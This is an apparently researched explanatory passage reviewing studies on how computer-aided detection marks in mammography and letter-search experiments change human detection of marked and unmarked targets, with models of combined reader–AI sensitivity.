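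Seven points is a better estimate of the effect of this generation of software than Alberdi and colleagues' 25, because the same readers took part in both conditions and the researchers chose cases by whether and when the women developed cancer, not by whether the software had failed. Still, two thirds of the women had cancer or would develop it, a far higher share than in screening.

### Marks of different accuracy

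Bin Zheng and colleagues instead varied the accuracy of the marks while keeping the images the same. In *Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms* (Poller, Zheng and colleagues, 2002), one radiologist read 120 mammograms containing 57 masses and 38 clusters of microcalcifications, both without marks and in four conditions with marks. The marks covered either 90 or 50 percent of the abnormalities, with either 0.5 or 2 false marks per image. When there were marks, the radiologist ignored the marked regions and reported only suspicious areas elsewhere.

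The radiologist detected 76 percent of abnormalities without marks on the images, but only 43 to 60 percent of unmarked abnormalities when the images had marks. Increasing the false marks from 0.5 to 2 per image further lowered detection outside the marked regions. This last result fits better with marks drawing attention away from the rest of the image, as the circle did in the chest X-ray experiment with briefly flashed images, than with reliance on the software. More false marks make the software less accurate and the absence of a mark slightly less informative, so the radiologist would have less reason to rely on it.

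The result comes from one radiologist doing an artificial task. The 76 percent rate covers all 95 abnormalities, while the lower rates cover only the unmarked ones. If the unmarked ones were harder to detect than average, that explains part of the drop. When 90 percent of the abnormalities were marked, only about ten were unmarked, so each one the radiologist missed lowered the detection rate by about 10 points. Poller and colleagues warned that with poor software, lower detection in unmarked areas might cancel out the gains from marks.

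### Screening practice and the dispute over harm

Large studies of ordinary screening could show whether the software changed overall results, but they did not separate marked cancers from unmarked ones. Between 1998 and 2002, seven of 43 mammography facilities in three US states adopted ImageChecker. The full data covered 222,135 women and 429,345 mammograms. At the seven facilities, specificity fell from 90.2 to 87.2 percent after adoption, and the biopsy rate rose by about 20 percent. Sensitivity rose from 80.4 to 84.0 percent, but the rise was not statistically significant (P = 0.32), and only 156 of the women screened with the software had cancer. Across all 43 facilities, the area under the ROC curve was 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without it.

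These results appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2007 and intensified an existing argument. Yee's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes a 2008 study that reported higher sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls. In a British trial, one reader with the software did about as well as two readers, according to AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* (2008). That was useful for countries where two people read every mammogram, but it did not show how the same reader would have done without the software.

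In 2009, *Radiology* published opposing articles by two radiologists. Robyn Birdwell argued that the weight of the evidence supported using the software in screening, while Liane Philpotts asked whether it could harm interpretation. Both positions had support because the available studies measured different things.

Some of the favourable evidence came from studies in which radiologists recorded an unaided reading and then looked at the software's marks. In *Screening mammograms* (2006), radiologists found 105 cancers unaided and eight more after looking at the marks, an increase of 7.6 percent. The study counted only these 113 cancers. This excluded any unmarked cancer that the radiologist also missed, so the study could not show whether the software made such misses more common.

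Higher sensitivity could also come from a greater willingness to recall. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* tested 19 radiologists on 120 cases, including 31 interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after a negative screen. With the software, detection at the earlier, negative screen rose from 32.2 to 42.1 percent, while recalls of women without cancer rose from 16.9 to 23.9 percent. The readers were hardly any better at telling cancer from normal tissue, since these averages give a d-prime of about 0.50 without the software and 0.51 with it.

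A larger analysis in 2011, led by Joshua Fenton, covered 1.6 million mammograms from more than 680,000 women at 90 facilities between 1998 and 2006. Twenty-five facilities used the software, for an average of 27.5 months. Of the 7,722 women with breast cancer, 1,013 had been screened with it. NEJM Clinician reports that after adoption, specificity fell from 91.9 to 91.4 percent, recalls rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent, and sensitivity did not change. Some radiologists objected that the programs had since improved. In AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study*, the radiologist Wendie Berg called the findings a warning about complacency. She feared that radiologists had stopped properly following up subtle masses, even though they knew the software was worse at marking masses than calcifications.

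In 2015 Constance Lehman led an analysis of digital mammograms taken between 2003 and 2009, which 271 radiologists had read in everyday practice. They read 495,818 with the software and 129,807 without it.

| | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all radiologists | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity, all radiologists | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
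| Sensitivity, 107 radiologists who read both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

Only the last difference in the table was statistically significant. These 107 radiologists had about half the odds of detecting a cancer when they used the software (odds ratio 0.53, 95 percent confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). In a statement from the Group Health Research Institute (2015), Lehman suggested that radiologists might depend too much on the software and ignore suspicious lesions it had not marked.

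The same radiologists read with and without the software, but they read different mammograms each way. The analysis adjusted for the women's age, race or ethnicity, and time since their last mammogram, but radiologists may still have used the software for more difficult cases. Half of the 107 radiologists used it for at least 93 percent of their readings, which left relatively few unaided readings to compare.

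Total sensitivity fell by 6.3 percentage points among the 107 radiologists, which is also implausibly large for unmarked cancers alone to explain. The software left 27 of 113 cancers (24 percent) unmarked in *Screening mammograms*, and 34 of 341 (10 percent) in a large community practice described in AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD put to the test in high-volume community practice*. To produce that fall, readers' detection of unmarked cancers would have to drop by about 25 percentage points if a quarter of cancers are unmarked, or by 63 points if a tenth are.

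Studies of routine practice could easily miss a real drop in the detection of unmarked cancers. If readers' sensitivity for unmarked cancers fell by 7.3 percentage points, as in Taplin's experiment, and 10 to 24 percent of cancers were unmarked, total sensitivity would fall by only 0.7 to 1.7 points. In Lehman's analysis, the confidence interval for sensitivity without the software ran from 84.5 to 89.7 percent, far too wide to detect such a change. Unchanged total sensitivity is therefore weak evidence that readers found unmarked cancers as often as before.

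### Less search or less suspicion

None of these studies recorded where readers looked, so they could not show why readers missed unmarked cancers. Alberdi and colleagues proposed two explanations, both of which lead to the same decision not to recall. Readers may have stopped searching too early when they saw no marks, or they may have found something ambiguous and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

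Knowing whether readers looked at the films or the marks first would help to separate these explanations, but the experiment did not control the order. Readers were instructed to examine the films first, but they noted their findings on a paper copy that already showed the marks, so they could see at any time that a case had none. Readers who followed the instructions would have searched the films before learning this. The missing marks could then have affected their decisions but not their search, unless they had cut the first reading short in anticipation of the marks. Readers who glanced at the paper first could have searched less from the start.

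Taplin's design largely rules out differences between readers as the explanation for its 7-point loss, but either of Alberdi and colleagues' explanations could still account for it. Those two explanations need different remedies. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* describes a rule that radiologists must not disregard a finding because the software did not mark it. Following that rule would keep readers from dismissing a suspicious spot they had noticed, but it would not help with a cancer they had never looked at.

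## Laboratory eye-tracking of marked and unmarked targets

Trafton Drew, Corbin Cunningham and Jeremy Wolfe recorded eye movements to find out whether marks change where people look, using letters in place of mammograms. *When and why might a computer-aided detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?* (2012) reports their two experiments, in which 47 observers without medical training searched for a T among Ls in cloud-like noise. Half of the images contained a T. The noise had the same mix of coarse and fine detail as a mammogram (Kneusel and Mozer, *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, 2016).

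A simulated AI circled 75 percent of the Ts and 10 percent of the Ls. The researchers compared searches with these marks to unaided searches. Because they chose which targets to leave unmarked, they could compare those targets with equally difficult ones in the unaided searches.

### Hidden letters and visible letters

In the first experiment, the noise hid the letters, so a mark was useful mainly because it showed where a T might be. Unaided observers detected 81 percent of targets. With the AI, they detected 97 percent of marked targets but only 56 percent of unmarked ones. The AI lowered detection of unmarked targets by 25 percentage points. Alberdi and colleagues found the same drop for unmarked mammograms, but their unaided readers may just have been more willing to recall women.

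Drew told AuntMinnie that the gain on marked targets and the loss on unmarked ones roughly cancelled out (*CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*). In the hidden-letter experiment, the gain slightly outweighed the loss because three quarters of the targets were marked, and overall detection rose to about 87 percent.

In the second experiment, the letters were easy to see but a T was hard to tell from an L, so a mark helped observers identify letters rather than find them. The paper reports detection of marked targets as both 83 and 87 percent, but only 87 fits its overall rate of 84 percent. Observers showed no significant loss on unmarked targets. A small loss may have gone undetected in a sample of this size, but there was no loss close to the 25 points seen in the hidden-letter experiment.

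This contrast suggests that marks do the most harm when people depend on them to know where to look. An observer who can see every letter on the screen does not need a circle to find one. Similarly, some lesions are easy to see but hard to classify, while others lie in dense tissue where a reader may never notice them.

### Where the observers looked

The marks guided observers' gaze. On average, observers first fixated marked targets after 530 milliseconds, compared with 1,918 milliseconds for unmarked targets. They were also more likely to never fixate a target if it was unmarked. AuntMinnie reported that they spent more time looking at marked areas and less time searching elsewhere, including the blank areas between letters.

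Total search time did not differ between aided and unaided searches, but the marks changed how observers divided that time across the image.

Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe explained this by proposing that people give each image a roughly fixed amount of time. If someone spends 10 seconds on an image and two false marks take up 1.5 seconds each, 7 seconds are left for the rest of the image, 30 percent less than without the marks. On this account the observer runs out of time with less of the image examined, rather than feeling satisfied and stopping early, as in satisfaction of search.

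The fixed-time account also implies that more false marks should cause more misses elsewhere, since each mark takes time to inspect and reject. Poller and colleagues saw this pattern in the one radiologist they studied.

### Why lower coverage does not explain the misses

The larger loss in detection came with the smaller fall in coverage, which is the opposite of what we would expect if observers missed unmarked targets because they had searched less of the image.

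| | Coverage, unaided | Coverage, AI on | Detection of unmarked targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden letters | 42.4% | 40.5% | Fell from 81% to 56% |
| Visible letters | 38.5% | 31.8% | No significant loss |

Coverage fell by less than 2 percentage points when the letters were hidden, and this difference disappeared when the researchers assumed a larger useful field of view. When the letters were visible, coverage fell by almost 7 points, about a sixth of the unaided figure, without a clear increase in misses. Lower coverage alone therefore can't explain the misses.

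One reason is that coverage measures the area searched, whether or not it contains anything. An observer who can spot letters without looking near them can skip the empty noise in between, which lowers coverage without causing misses. When the noise hides the letters, the observer has to look close to each one. Moving a few fixations from unmarked letters to marked ones could then cause many misses, even if the total area covered hardly changes.

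A later experiment supports this explanation. In *Errors in Visual Search*, Li, Wolfe and Hulleman had 20 students search for a T among 24 letters in noise while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Each image appeared twice, once with a yellow square around every letter. The squares showed where the letters were but not which one was the T. They reduced misses only for the faintest targets, those closest in brightness to the background. With the squares on, participants looked closer to the letters and so missed fewer faint targets through never fixating them. They had looked briefly at most of the faint targets they still missed.

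Getting the eyes to the right place is therefore a large part of finding a faint target, but not of finding a conspicuous one. Marking every letter guided the eyes to all of them equally, whereas the simulated AI in the 2012 experiments marked only three quarters of the targets.

In *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) also found lower coverage without a significant rise in missed unmarked targets.

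Observers' decisions may also explain part of the 25-point loss. An observer who glimpsed a faint unmarked letter could have called it an L because it had no circle. The gaze results show that observers did not see some unmarked targets, but do not rule out that they looked at others and dismissed them.

### Stopping early

Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, found that marks can make people give up sooner, which is a further problem for the fixed-time account. They analysed data from 163 people, most of whom took part online. Each image had 12 letters in noise, and a third of the images contained a T.

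One group searched without marks. The other two groups saw a red circle on every image that contained a T. For the group with reliable marks, the circle surrounded the T in 75 percent of these images and an L in the rest. For the group with unreliable marks, it surrounded the T in 25 percent and an L in the rest. Both groups also saw a circle around an L in half of the images without a T. The researchers did not tell either group how accurate the circles were.

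| | No marks | Unreliable marks | Reliable marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets detected, circle on the T | 63% | 84% | 89% |
| Targets detected, circle on an L | 63% | 62% | 42% |
| Time to answer correctly that there was no T, circle on an L | 4.4 s | 4.5 s | 3.3 s |
| Time to answer correctly that there was no T, no circle | 4.4 s | 4.4 s | 3.5 s |

(The first column gives the same measures for people who saw no circles.)

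Reliable marks lowered detection of unmarked targets by 21 points. The marks also led people to spend about a quarter less time searching before correctly answering that there was no T, which should not happen if people give each image a fixed amount of time. The 2012 result may still be compatible with early stopping, because images in that experiment could have several marks, and the time people spent inspecting them may have hidden the time they saved by giving up sooner.

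Unreliable marks caused no loss, although people clearly looked at them. When the T was circled, people in this group found it in an average of 2.4 seconds, compared with 3.3 seconds without marks. The circles looked the same in both groups, so a mark that draws the eye is not enough to cause the loss in this task. For the loss to occur, people also had to learn that the marks were usually right. They seem to have learned this quickly, because an exploratory analysis found a loss of 17 points within the first 30 images.

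Some of the early stopping was reasonable. In a set of 300 images, 100 contained a T and another 100 had a circle but no T. With reliable marks, the circle was on an L in 25 of the images with a T and in all 100 circled images without one. Someone who had rejected the circled letter therefore had a 20 percent chance (25 in 125) of finding a T elsewhere. With unreliable marks, the chance was 43 percent (75 in 175). Participants estimated these chances at 23 and 37 percent. The paper gives the correct answers as 12.5 and 37.5 percent because it divides by all images with a circle, including those where the circle was on the T.

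Across all images, people with reliable marks were less cautious about reporting a T than people with unreliable marks. On images with a circle around an L, however, they were somewhat more cautious, and reported a T that wasn't there 4 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for people with unreliable marks. With detection rates of 42 percent for people with reliable marks and 62 percent for people with unreliable marks, d-prime was about 1.55 and 1.86, respectively. A stricter threshold therefore explains only part of the difference between the groups. We would expect the rest if people with reliable marks had gathered less information before answering.

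The experiment could not test detection on images with no marks, because such images never contained a T in the two groups with circles. Participants did not seem to notice this. Those with reliable marks thought that about 18 percent of unmarked images had a target, and they searched these images for almost a second less than the group that never saw marks.

Marking some targets does not always harm detection of unmarked ones in the laboratory. *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness*, a Flinders University thesis, describes an eye-tracked experiment in which cues marked frequent threat characters with perfect accuracy and never marked a rare kind. The cues improved detection of the frequent threats without the predicted loss on the rare ones, although there was a trend towards one. The absence of a cue gives no information about a kind of target that the cue never marks, so a searcher who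 understands this has no reason to rely on that absence.

### From letters to medical images

These experiments show that marks can cause people to miss targets that are no harder than the ones they find unaided, but they are a poor guide to the size of the effect in radiologists. A T can appear anywhere in the noise, whereas a radiologist knows where cancers tend to occur and which tissue to check twice. Students and online volunteers also face no consequences for missing a letter. Moher and colleagues defend simple images by arguing that experts and novices share the same basic capacities for visual search, and that letters allow exact control over how faint and frequent the targets are.

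The simulated AI also left targets unmarked regardless of their difficulty, which probably makes the loss in detection look larger than it would be in the clinic. Unaided observers found 81 percent of the hidden letters, so observers using the AI could miss many letters they would have found on their own.

The high share of images with a target, by contrast, would tend to make the loss on unmarked targets smaller than in screening. When half of the images contain a T and the AI marks 75 percent of Ts and 10 percent of Ls, an image with no marks has about a one in five chance of containing a T. The observers in 2012 therefore had good reason to keep looking. In screening, an image without marks is almost always normal, and Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020) found in *Worse in real life* that the loss on unmarked targets grew when targets were rare.

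### Graded marks

The software scores how suspicious each spot is and circles only those that score above a threshold. A spot that narrowly misses the threshold therefore looks the same to the reader as one the software scored as entirely harmless. A graded display would show the difference, for example by using a stronger colour for a more suspicious spot.

Yes-or-no marks can discard substantial information. Suppose the software's scores for targets and harmless items follow two normal curves that are 2.5 standard deviations apart, with the threshold halfway between them. The software then marks about 90 percent of targets and 10 percent of harmless items, so a missing mark lowers the odds of a target by a factor of about 9. But an item just below the threshold is almost equally likely to come from either curve, so its score should leave the odds nearly unchanged. An item one standard deviation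 lower should reduce them by a factor of e^2.5, or about 12, but yes-or-no marks don't show the reader this difference.

Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe compared yes-or-no marks with graded marks in 2016. Untrained observers saw six patches of coloured dots, chose the one that looked most like a target, and rated how sure they were. Target patches were slightly redder than the others. The simulated AI used a separate hidden signal about each patch, so the observer and the AI together had more information than either alone. In the yes-or-no version, a grey ring surrounded 90 percent of targets and 10 percent of other patches. In the graded version, every patch had a turquoise ring, and the colour was stronger where the AI's signal was stronger.

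Observers were more accurate with graded rings, as measured by the area under the ROC curve (P = 0.017), and took no longer. The advantage was weaker in a second experiment, where graded rings did significantly better than yes-or-no rings with a lenient threshold but not significantly better than those with a stricter threshold (P = 0.10).

A third experiment suggests that graded marks may do little to help observers detect unmarked targets. Only patches above the threshold had graded colours, and the rest were left plain, as in a yes-or-no display. Observers still did better than with yes-or-no marks, and not significantly worse than with colours for every patch. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from helping people judge which marks to accept. The ROC area combined marked and unmarked targets, so it doesn't separately measure detection of the unmarked ones. The six patches were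 also in plain view, so observers had little chance of overlooking one.

Kneusel and Mozer used a more demanding search. In their first experiment, 25 people had 15 seconds to click on all ten 2s among 100 handwritten digits. A simulated AI made likely 2s darker and other digits paler, but it often erred, leaving some 2s hard to see against the background. People searching with the shading stayed ahead of those without it throughout the 15 seconds. If they had relied on it too much, they would have found the dark 2s quickly and then fallen behind on the pale ones. Even with a weak AI whose d-prime was 0.75, they had found 54 percent of the 2s at the halfway point, compared with 49 percent without shading. The researchers advise caution about this last comparison because they had tried several measures before finding a difference.

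Three of Kneusel and Mozer's seven experiments used natural images and a real neural network instead of digits and a simulated AI. Across all seven, graded shading produced better results than boxes around likely targets. However, a lightly shaded target is not quite equivalent to an unmarked lesion. In the first experiment, each array had ten 2s and people were told to click on all of them, so they had a reason to keep searching after finding the darkly shaded ones.

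### Marks that appear only on request

Another way to avoid the effect of a missing mark is to show the marks only after the reader has looked at the image. Kneusel and Mozer describe a 2004 experiment in which Bin Zheng and colleagues varied when radiologists saw the marks. Marks shown after an initial reading had little effect, while marks shown with the image lowered detection of unmarked abnormalities.

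An interactive display shows a mark only if the reader clicks on a suspicious spot. Every image starts unmarked, so the absence of marks doesn't reassure the reader, and no circle draws the eye away from the rest of the image.

*Worse in real life* used letters to test a display that shows the AI's opinion only after the viewer selects a region. As AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* describes, 31 students used this interactive display and 30 others searched with ordinary marks. The group with ordinary marks was much less likely to detect a target if the AI had left it unmarked, while the interactive group showed no such loss. The paper suggests that ordinary marks lead people to demand more evidence before reporting anything unmarked, and that the interactive display may avoid this. But it tested the displays in separate experiments with different students,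 instead of assigning students to one display or the other within a single trial.

The drawback of this protection is that the AI no longer shows people where to look. A searcher who never notices a target will not click on it, so the AI cannot help with search errors. In the experiment with click-to-reveal marks, the AI helped only slightly when targets were rare and not at all when they were common.

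Sabo and Sarno (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Use of Computer-aided Detection Systems*, found that students with an interactive display, who had to call up the AI's marks on each image, did no better than students with no AI. The study divided 50 students among five conditions and had them look for a T among Ls spread over 13 layers, like the slices of a three-dimensional mammogram. Students with yes-or-no or graded marks detected 39 percent more targets on average than students in the other conditions, and answered 16.6 seconds faster. With about ten students in each condition, the study could have detected only large differences, and the results do not separate marked from unmarked targets.

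In *Suspicious minds*, Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2020) tracked the eyes of more than 40 volunteers without medical training as they used an interactive display to search computer-generated images for clusters of microcalcifications. Forty percent of the images contained clusters. Marks were available for 36 of the 40 clusters and for an average of two harmless spots per image.

| | Unaided | Interactive marks |
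|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 65.1% | 66.0% |
| Clusters detected | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| False reports per image | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Time per image | 12.1 s | 13.4 s |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The display did not reduce visual search, but it also did not help people find more clusters. A typical participant clicked on only 15 of the 36 clusters for which a mark was available, so most of the AI's correct marks never appeared.

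The absence of a mark still influenced participants after they clicked. A typical participant clicked about 107 times on spots with no mark available and reported a cluster at only about 1 percent of them. Du-Crow and colleagues suggest that participants took the absence of a mark as reassurance that the spot was harmless. This reliance occurs at the decision stage, after the reader has found the spot. A participant who clicked on one of the four unmarked clusters could have dismissed it for the same reason, but four are too few to measure how often this happened.

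In a second experiment, with 43 participants, some images also came with a score from 1 to 10 for how likely they were to contain a cluster, restoring a signal that people could see before they started searching. Participants spent over 10 percent longer on images that scored above 5 than on the same images without a score, and over 5 percent less time on those that scored below 4. They made at least a third more false reports on images that scored above 7, but did not detect significantly more clusters, even at a score of 10. Each low score appeared on only one or two images that contained a cluster, too few to show whether the shorter searches led to more misses.

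## Why reader and AI together find less than independent detection predicts

Around 2000, researchers forecast how many more cancers mammography software would help detect by collecting cancers that radiologists had missed and counting how many the software marked. Warren Burhenne, Wood and colleagues (2000) made such a forecast in *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography*. Their forecast assumed that a radiologist who saw a correct mark would accept it.

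*Improvement in sensitivity of screening mammography with computer-aided detection* (2003) shows how researchers assembled a set of missed cancers. Three radiologists reviewed 377 mammograms that had looked normal or benign to the original readers 9 to 24 months before a cancer diagnosis. They recommended further tests in 313 cases, but the area that concerned them matched the later cancer in only 177. Only those 177 counted as missed cancers, so the set left out the other 200, which probably included the cancers that were hardest to see.

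*Computers Significantly Increase Breast Cancer Detection Rate*, a 2004 press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reported that software had marked 71 percent of cancers missed by two readers. If radiologists find 80 of every 100 cancers and the software marks 71 percent of the other 20, together they would be expected to find about 94. But the 71 percent figure doesn't measure how radiologists responded to the marks.

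In *Clinically missed cancer* (Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2012), eight radiologists read 300 film mammograms, 66 of which contained a cancer that the original readers had missed. On average, the eight ignored 71 percent of the AI's correct marks. At that rate, radiologists would find about 4 of the 14 extra cancers in the forecast.

The forecast also depended on radiologists still finding the 80 cancers they had found without help. The film-era program Second Look left 15 percent of such cancers unmarked, which would be 12 of the 80. If the software led radiologists to miss a third of those 12, the 4 missed cancers would cancel out the 4 extra ones.

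### The estimate and its three parts

The general version of such a forecast is the independent-detection estimate. Let r be the reader's unaided sensitivity and a the AI's sensitivity. If their misses are unrelated, both miss a lesion with probability (1 − r)(1 − a), so together they should find:

**estimate = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − a)**

If r and a are both 80 percent, the estimate is 96 percent. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, derived a version of this formula by treating the reader and the software as redundant engineering components, where one can catch what the other misses. They did not expect the independence assumption to hold.

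The estimate can also be written as a + (1 − a)r. In this form, the reader reports every lesion that the AI marks and finds the usual share, r, of those it leaves unmarked. What readers find in practice depends on their detection rate for marked lesions, hm, and for unmarked lesions, hu:

**actual sensitivity = a × hm + (1 − a) × hu**

One more quantity is needed to explain the difference. Let ru be the reader's unaided sensitivity on the lesions that the AI leaves unmarked. Subtracting the actual sensitivity from the estimate then gives exactly three terms:

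**shortfall = (1 − a)(r − ru) + a(1 − hm) + (1 − a)(ru − hu)**

The shortfall from the independent prediction has three parts. First, the lesions that the AI misses are harder than average for the reader too. Second, the reader dismisses some correct marks. Third, using the AI makes the reader miss more of the lesions it leaves unmarked, and this loss contributes in proportion to how common those lesions are.

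The table applies this to the 2012 experiment with hidden letters and to the invented set of 100 images used earlier to define the effect of a missing mark.

| | Hidden letters, 2012 | Invented images |
|---|---|---|
| Reader's unaided sensitivity (r) | 81% | 68% |
| AI's sensitivity (a) | 75% | 80% |
| Unaided sensitivity on unmarked targets (ru) | 81% | 40% |
| Marked targets found with AI (hm) | 97% | 95% |
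| Unmarked targets found with AI (hu) | 56% | 30% |
| **Independent-detection estimate** | **95.25%** | **93.6%** |
| **Actual sensitivity with AI** | **86.75%** | **82.0%** |
| Shortfall from shared difficulty | 0 points | 5.6 points |
| Shortfall from dismissed marks | 2.25 points | 4.0 points |
| Shortfall from loss on unmarked targets | 6.25 points | 2.0 points |

In the letter experiment, the loss on unmarked targets accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall. Shared difficulty contributes nothing because the unmarked targets were no harder than the rest. The total shortfall is larger in the invented images, but only about a sixth of it comes from readers missing unmarked lesions they would have found unaided. A reader and AI together can therefore fall short of the estimate without the reader having searched less.

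### Shared difficulty

The first term equals the covariance between the AI's misses and the unaided reader's misses, which measures how much they tend to miss the same lesions. Strigini and colleagues point out that having the reader and the software examine the films separately does not remove this covariance, because both still face the same difficult films. The covariance could also be negative if the software were especially good at finding lesions that readers overlook, and such software could help a team more than software with higher overall sensitivity.

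Second Look's results give a rough idea of how much detection is lost because AI and radiologists tend to miss the same cancers. It marked 85 percent of the cancers that radiologists had detected but only 63 percent of those they had overlooked. If radiologists detect 80 percent of cancers, Second Look would mark about 81 percent overall, and if their detections were independent, the two together would find 96 percent. Using the 63 percent figure for the cancers that radiologists miss lowers that estimate to about 93 percent. Both estimates assume that readers don't dismiss correct marks or skip parts of an image. The comparison is imperfect because the overlooked cancers came from earlier mammograms, when the tumours had had less time to grow.

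Unlike the general formula, the early forecasts allowed for some shared difficulty, because they were based on tests of the software on cancers that radiologists had missed. They left out the other two terms, which depend on how readers respond to the software.

Strigini and colleagues also used an example with invented but realistic numbers to show why average sensitivity is a poor guide to which software will help. In the example, 90 percent of cancers are easy and 10 percent are difficult. The software misses 7 percent of the easy ones and 41 percent of the difficult ones.

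| Share of cancers that readers miss | Software marks the cancer | Software leaves it unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 18% |
| Difficult | 40% | 90% |

Readers using this software miss 18.9 percent of all cancers. If the software missed one-tenth as many easy cancers, that figure would fall only to 18.7 percent, but the same improvement on difficult cancers would lower it to 17.1 percent. Readers would still miss 16.6 percent even if the software marked every cancer, because they would dismiss some correct marks.

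### Why readers dismiss correct marks

A mark can help a reader notice a lesion, but the reader still has to decide whether the marked feature is a lesion. Strigini and colleagues' first model separates these two steps. The reader and the software back each other up in detecting a lesion, but only the reader classifies it.

In Kundel's work on lung nodules, described earlier, 45 percent of misses were decision errors. Suppose a reader misses 20 percent of lesions and this split applies. The reader then fails to notice or recognise 11 percent of lesions and wrongly dismisses another 9 percent. Software that marks 80 percent of lesions, independently of the reader, would leave only 2.2 percent both unmarked and unnoticed. If the reader still wrongly dismisses about 1 in 10 of the lesions they notice, the two together find 88 percent, compared with the 96 percent that independent detection predicts.

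In this example the reader searches as thoroughly as before, does not rely on the absence of marks, and treats a marked spot like any other. The whole 8-point shortfall comes from correct marks that the reader looks at and rejects. Strigini and colleagues doubted that noticing a spot and classifying it are so separate, since readers may not do one and then the other, and may judge a spot differently because the software marked it. They therefore preferred a second model that does not assume this separation and uses the reader's error rates when the software succeeds and when it fails.

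### The break-even point

A team can fall short of the estimate and still find more lesions than the reader alone. Let rm be the reader's unaided sensitivity on the lesions that the AI marks. The AI raises total sensitivity when the gain on marked lesions outweighs the loss on unmarked ones:

**a × (hm − rm) > (1 − a) × (ru − hu)**

If the AI marks 75 percent of lesions, there are three marked lesions for every unmarked one. Total sensitivity then falls only if readers' sensitivity drops by more than 3 percentage points on unmarked lesions for each point it rises on marked ones.

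The same inequality gives the AI sensitivity at which the team breaks even, which is the loss on unmarked lesions divided by the sum of that loss and the gain on marked ones. In the hidden-letter experiment, detection rose 16 percentage points for marked targets and fell 25 for unmarked ones, so the break-even sensitivity was 25/41, or 61 percent. The simulated AI marked 75 percent of targets and raised total detection. If it had marked only half, with the same detection rates for marked and unmarked targets, total detection would have fallen from 81 percent without AI to 76.5 percent.

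The radiologists in Taplin's study gained only 0.4 points on marked cancers and lost 7.3 on unmarked ones, so the software would have had to mark about 95 percent of cancers for the gains to offset the losses. This figure is very uncertain because the gain was so small. If the radiologists had gained 2 points instead, marking 78 percent would have been enough.

Even if AI helps readers find as many cancers as it causes them to miss, some patients are harmed, because the missed cancers are in different people. In the handbook chapter *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues argue that designers of such software have to balance potential gains for some patients against damage to others. An average can also hide differences between readers and cases. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) warn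 that common methods of assessment may miss cases in which an aid makes decisions worse. They therefore reanalysed the British trial of ImageChecker, using regression to estimate how the software changed the probability of a correct decision.

### False alarms and the best use of an aid

The independent-detection estimate applies to a reader who accepts every correct mark. Readers do not know which marks are correct, so in practice they could reach that estimate only by also accepting many false ones. In Nishikawa and colleagues' study, radiologists' sensitivity rose by 9.9 percent with the software, and their callback rate rose by 12.1 percent. A combined measure of how well they located cancers and avoided false reports rose only from 0.641 to 0.659 (P = 0.06).

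A simpler task shows what a reader loses by aiming for the estimate. Suppose half of all images contain a target, and a person with a d-prime of 2 uses an aid that is right 93 percent of the time. The aid answers only yes or no, and its errors are unrelated to the person's.

| | Targets found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 84% | 16% |
| Aid alone | 93% | 7% |
| Yes if either says yes | 99% | 22% |
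| Best use of the aid's answer | 95% | 5% |

A person who reports a target whenever either they or the aid detects one will match the independent-detection estimate, but will raise four times as many false alarms as someone who uses the aid optimally. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the optimal approach is to adjust how much evidence to require after each of the aid's answers. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a psychology paper, gives the rule that the person should report a target only when their own evidence favours one by a factor of at least (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability of a target given the aid's answer. In this example, p is 7 percent after the aid reports no target, so the factor is 0.93/0.07, or about 13.

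This ideal user would find only about 39 percent of the targets that the aid missed, compared with 84 percent unaided. Even the most accurate use of an aid can therefore cause a large loss on unmarked targets, so such a loss alone does not prove careless reading. In cancer screening, however, missing a cancer is usually worse than recalling a healthy woman, which justifies a more lenient threshold. The example also leaves out visual search. The ideal user examines every image fully and then demands more evidence, whereas a reader who never looks at an unmarked region gathers no evidence about it.

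### How far people fall below the best combination

An aid that reports how strong its evidence is, rather than just yes or no, makes a better combination possible. Sorkin and Dai (1994), in *Signal-Detection Analysis of the Ideal Group*, worked out the best detection that a group can achieve, given its size, each member's d-prime and the correlation between what they observe. For two members with unrelated errors, the formula is:

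**best d-prime = √(d₁² + d₂²)**

A group performs best when it gives more weight to its more accurate member. Two equally accurate members gain less from each other when their errors are correlated. If each has a d-prime of 2, together they can reach 2.83 when their errors are unrelated, 2.53 when the correlation is 0.25, and no more than 2 when they always make the same errors.

People working with each other can come fairly close to this limit. Hays (1995), in *Analysis of Group Performance in Visual Signal Detection*, had eight people judge displays of nine gauges, alone and in groups. Pairs were relatively efficient, but efficiency fell as groups grew. Groups gave more weight to members who had more reliable information.

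People working with an automated aid did much worse. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) showed participants squares of blue and orange dots and asked which colour was more common. In each image, one colour had a 52 percent chance of filling any dot. The aid had a d-prime of 3 and was right 93 percent of the time, and participants knew this. In two of the three experiments, it also gave a number for the strength of its evidence. Each experiment had between 36 and 40 participants, who judged 100 images with the aid and 100 without.

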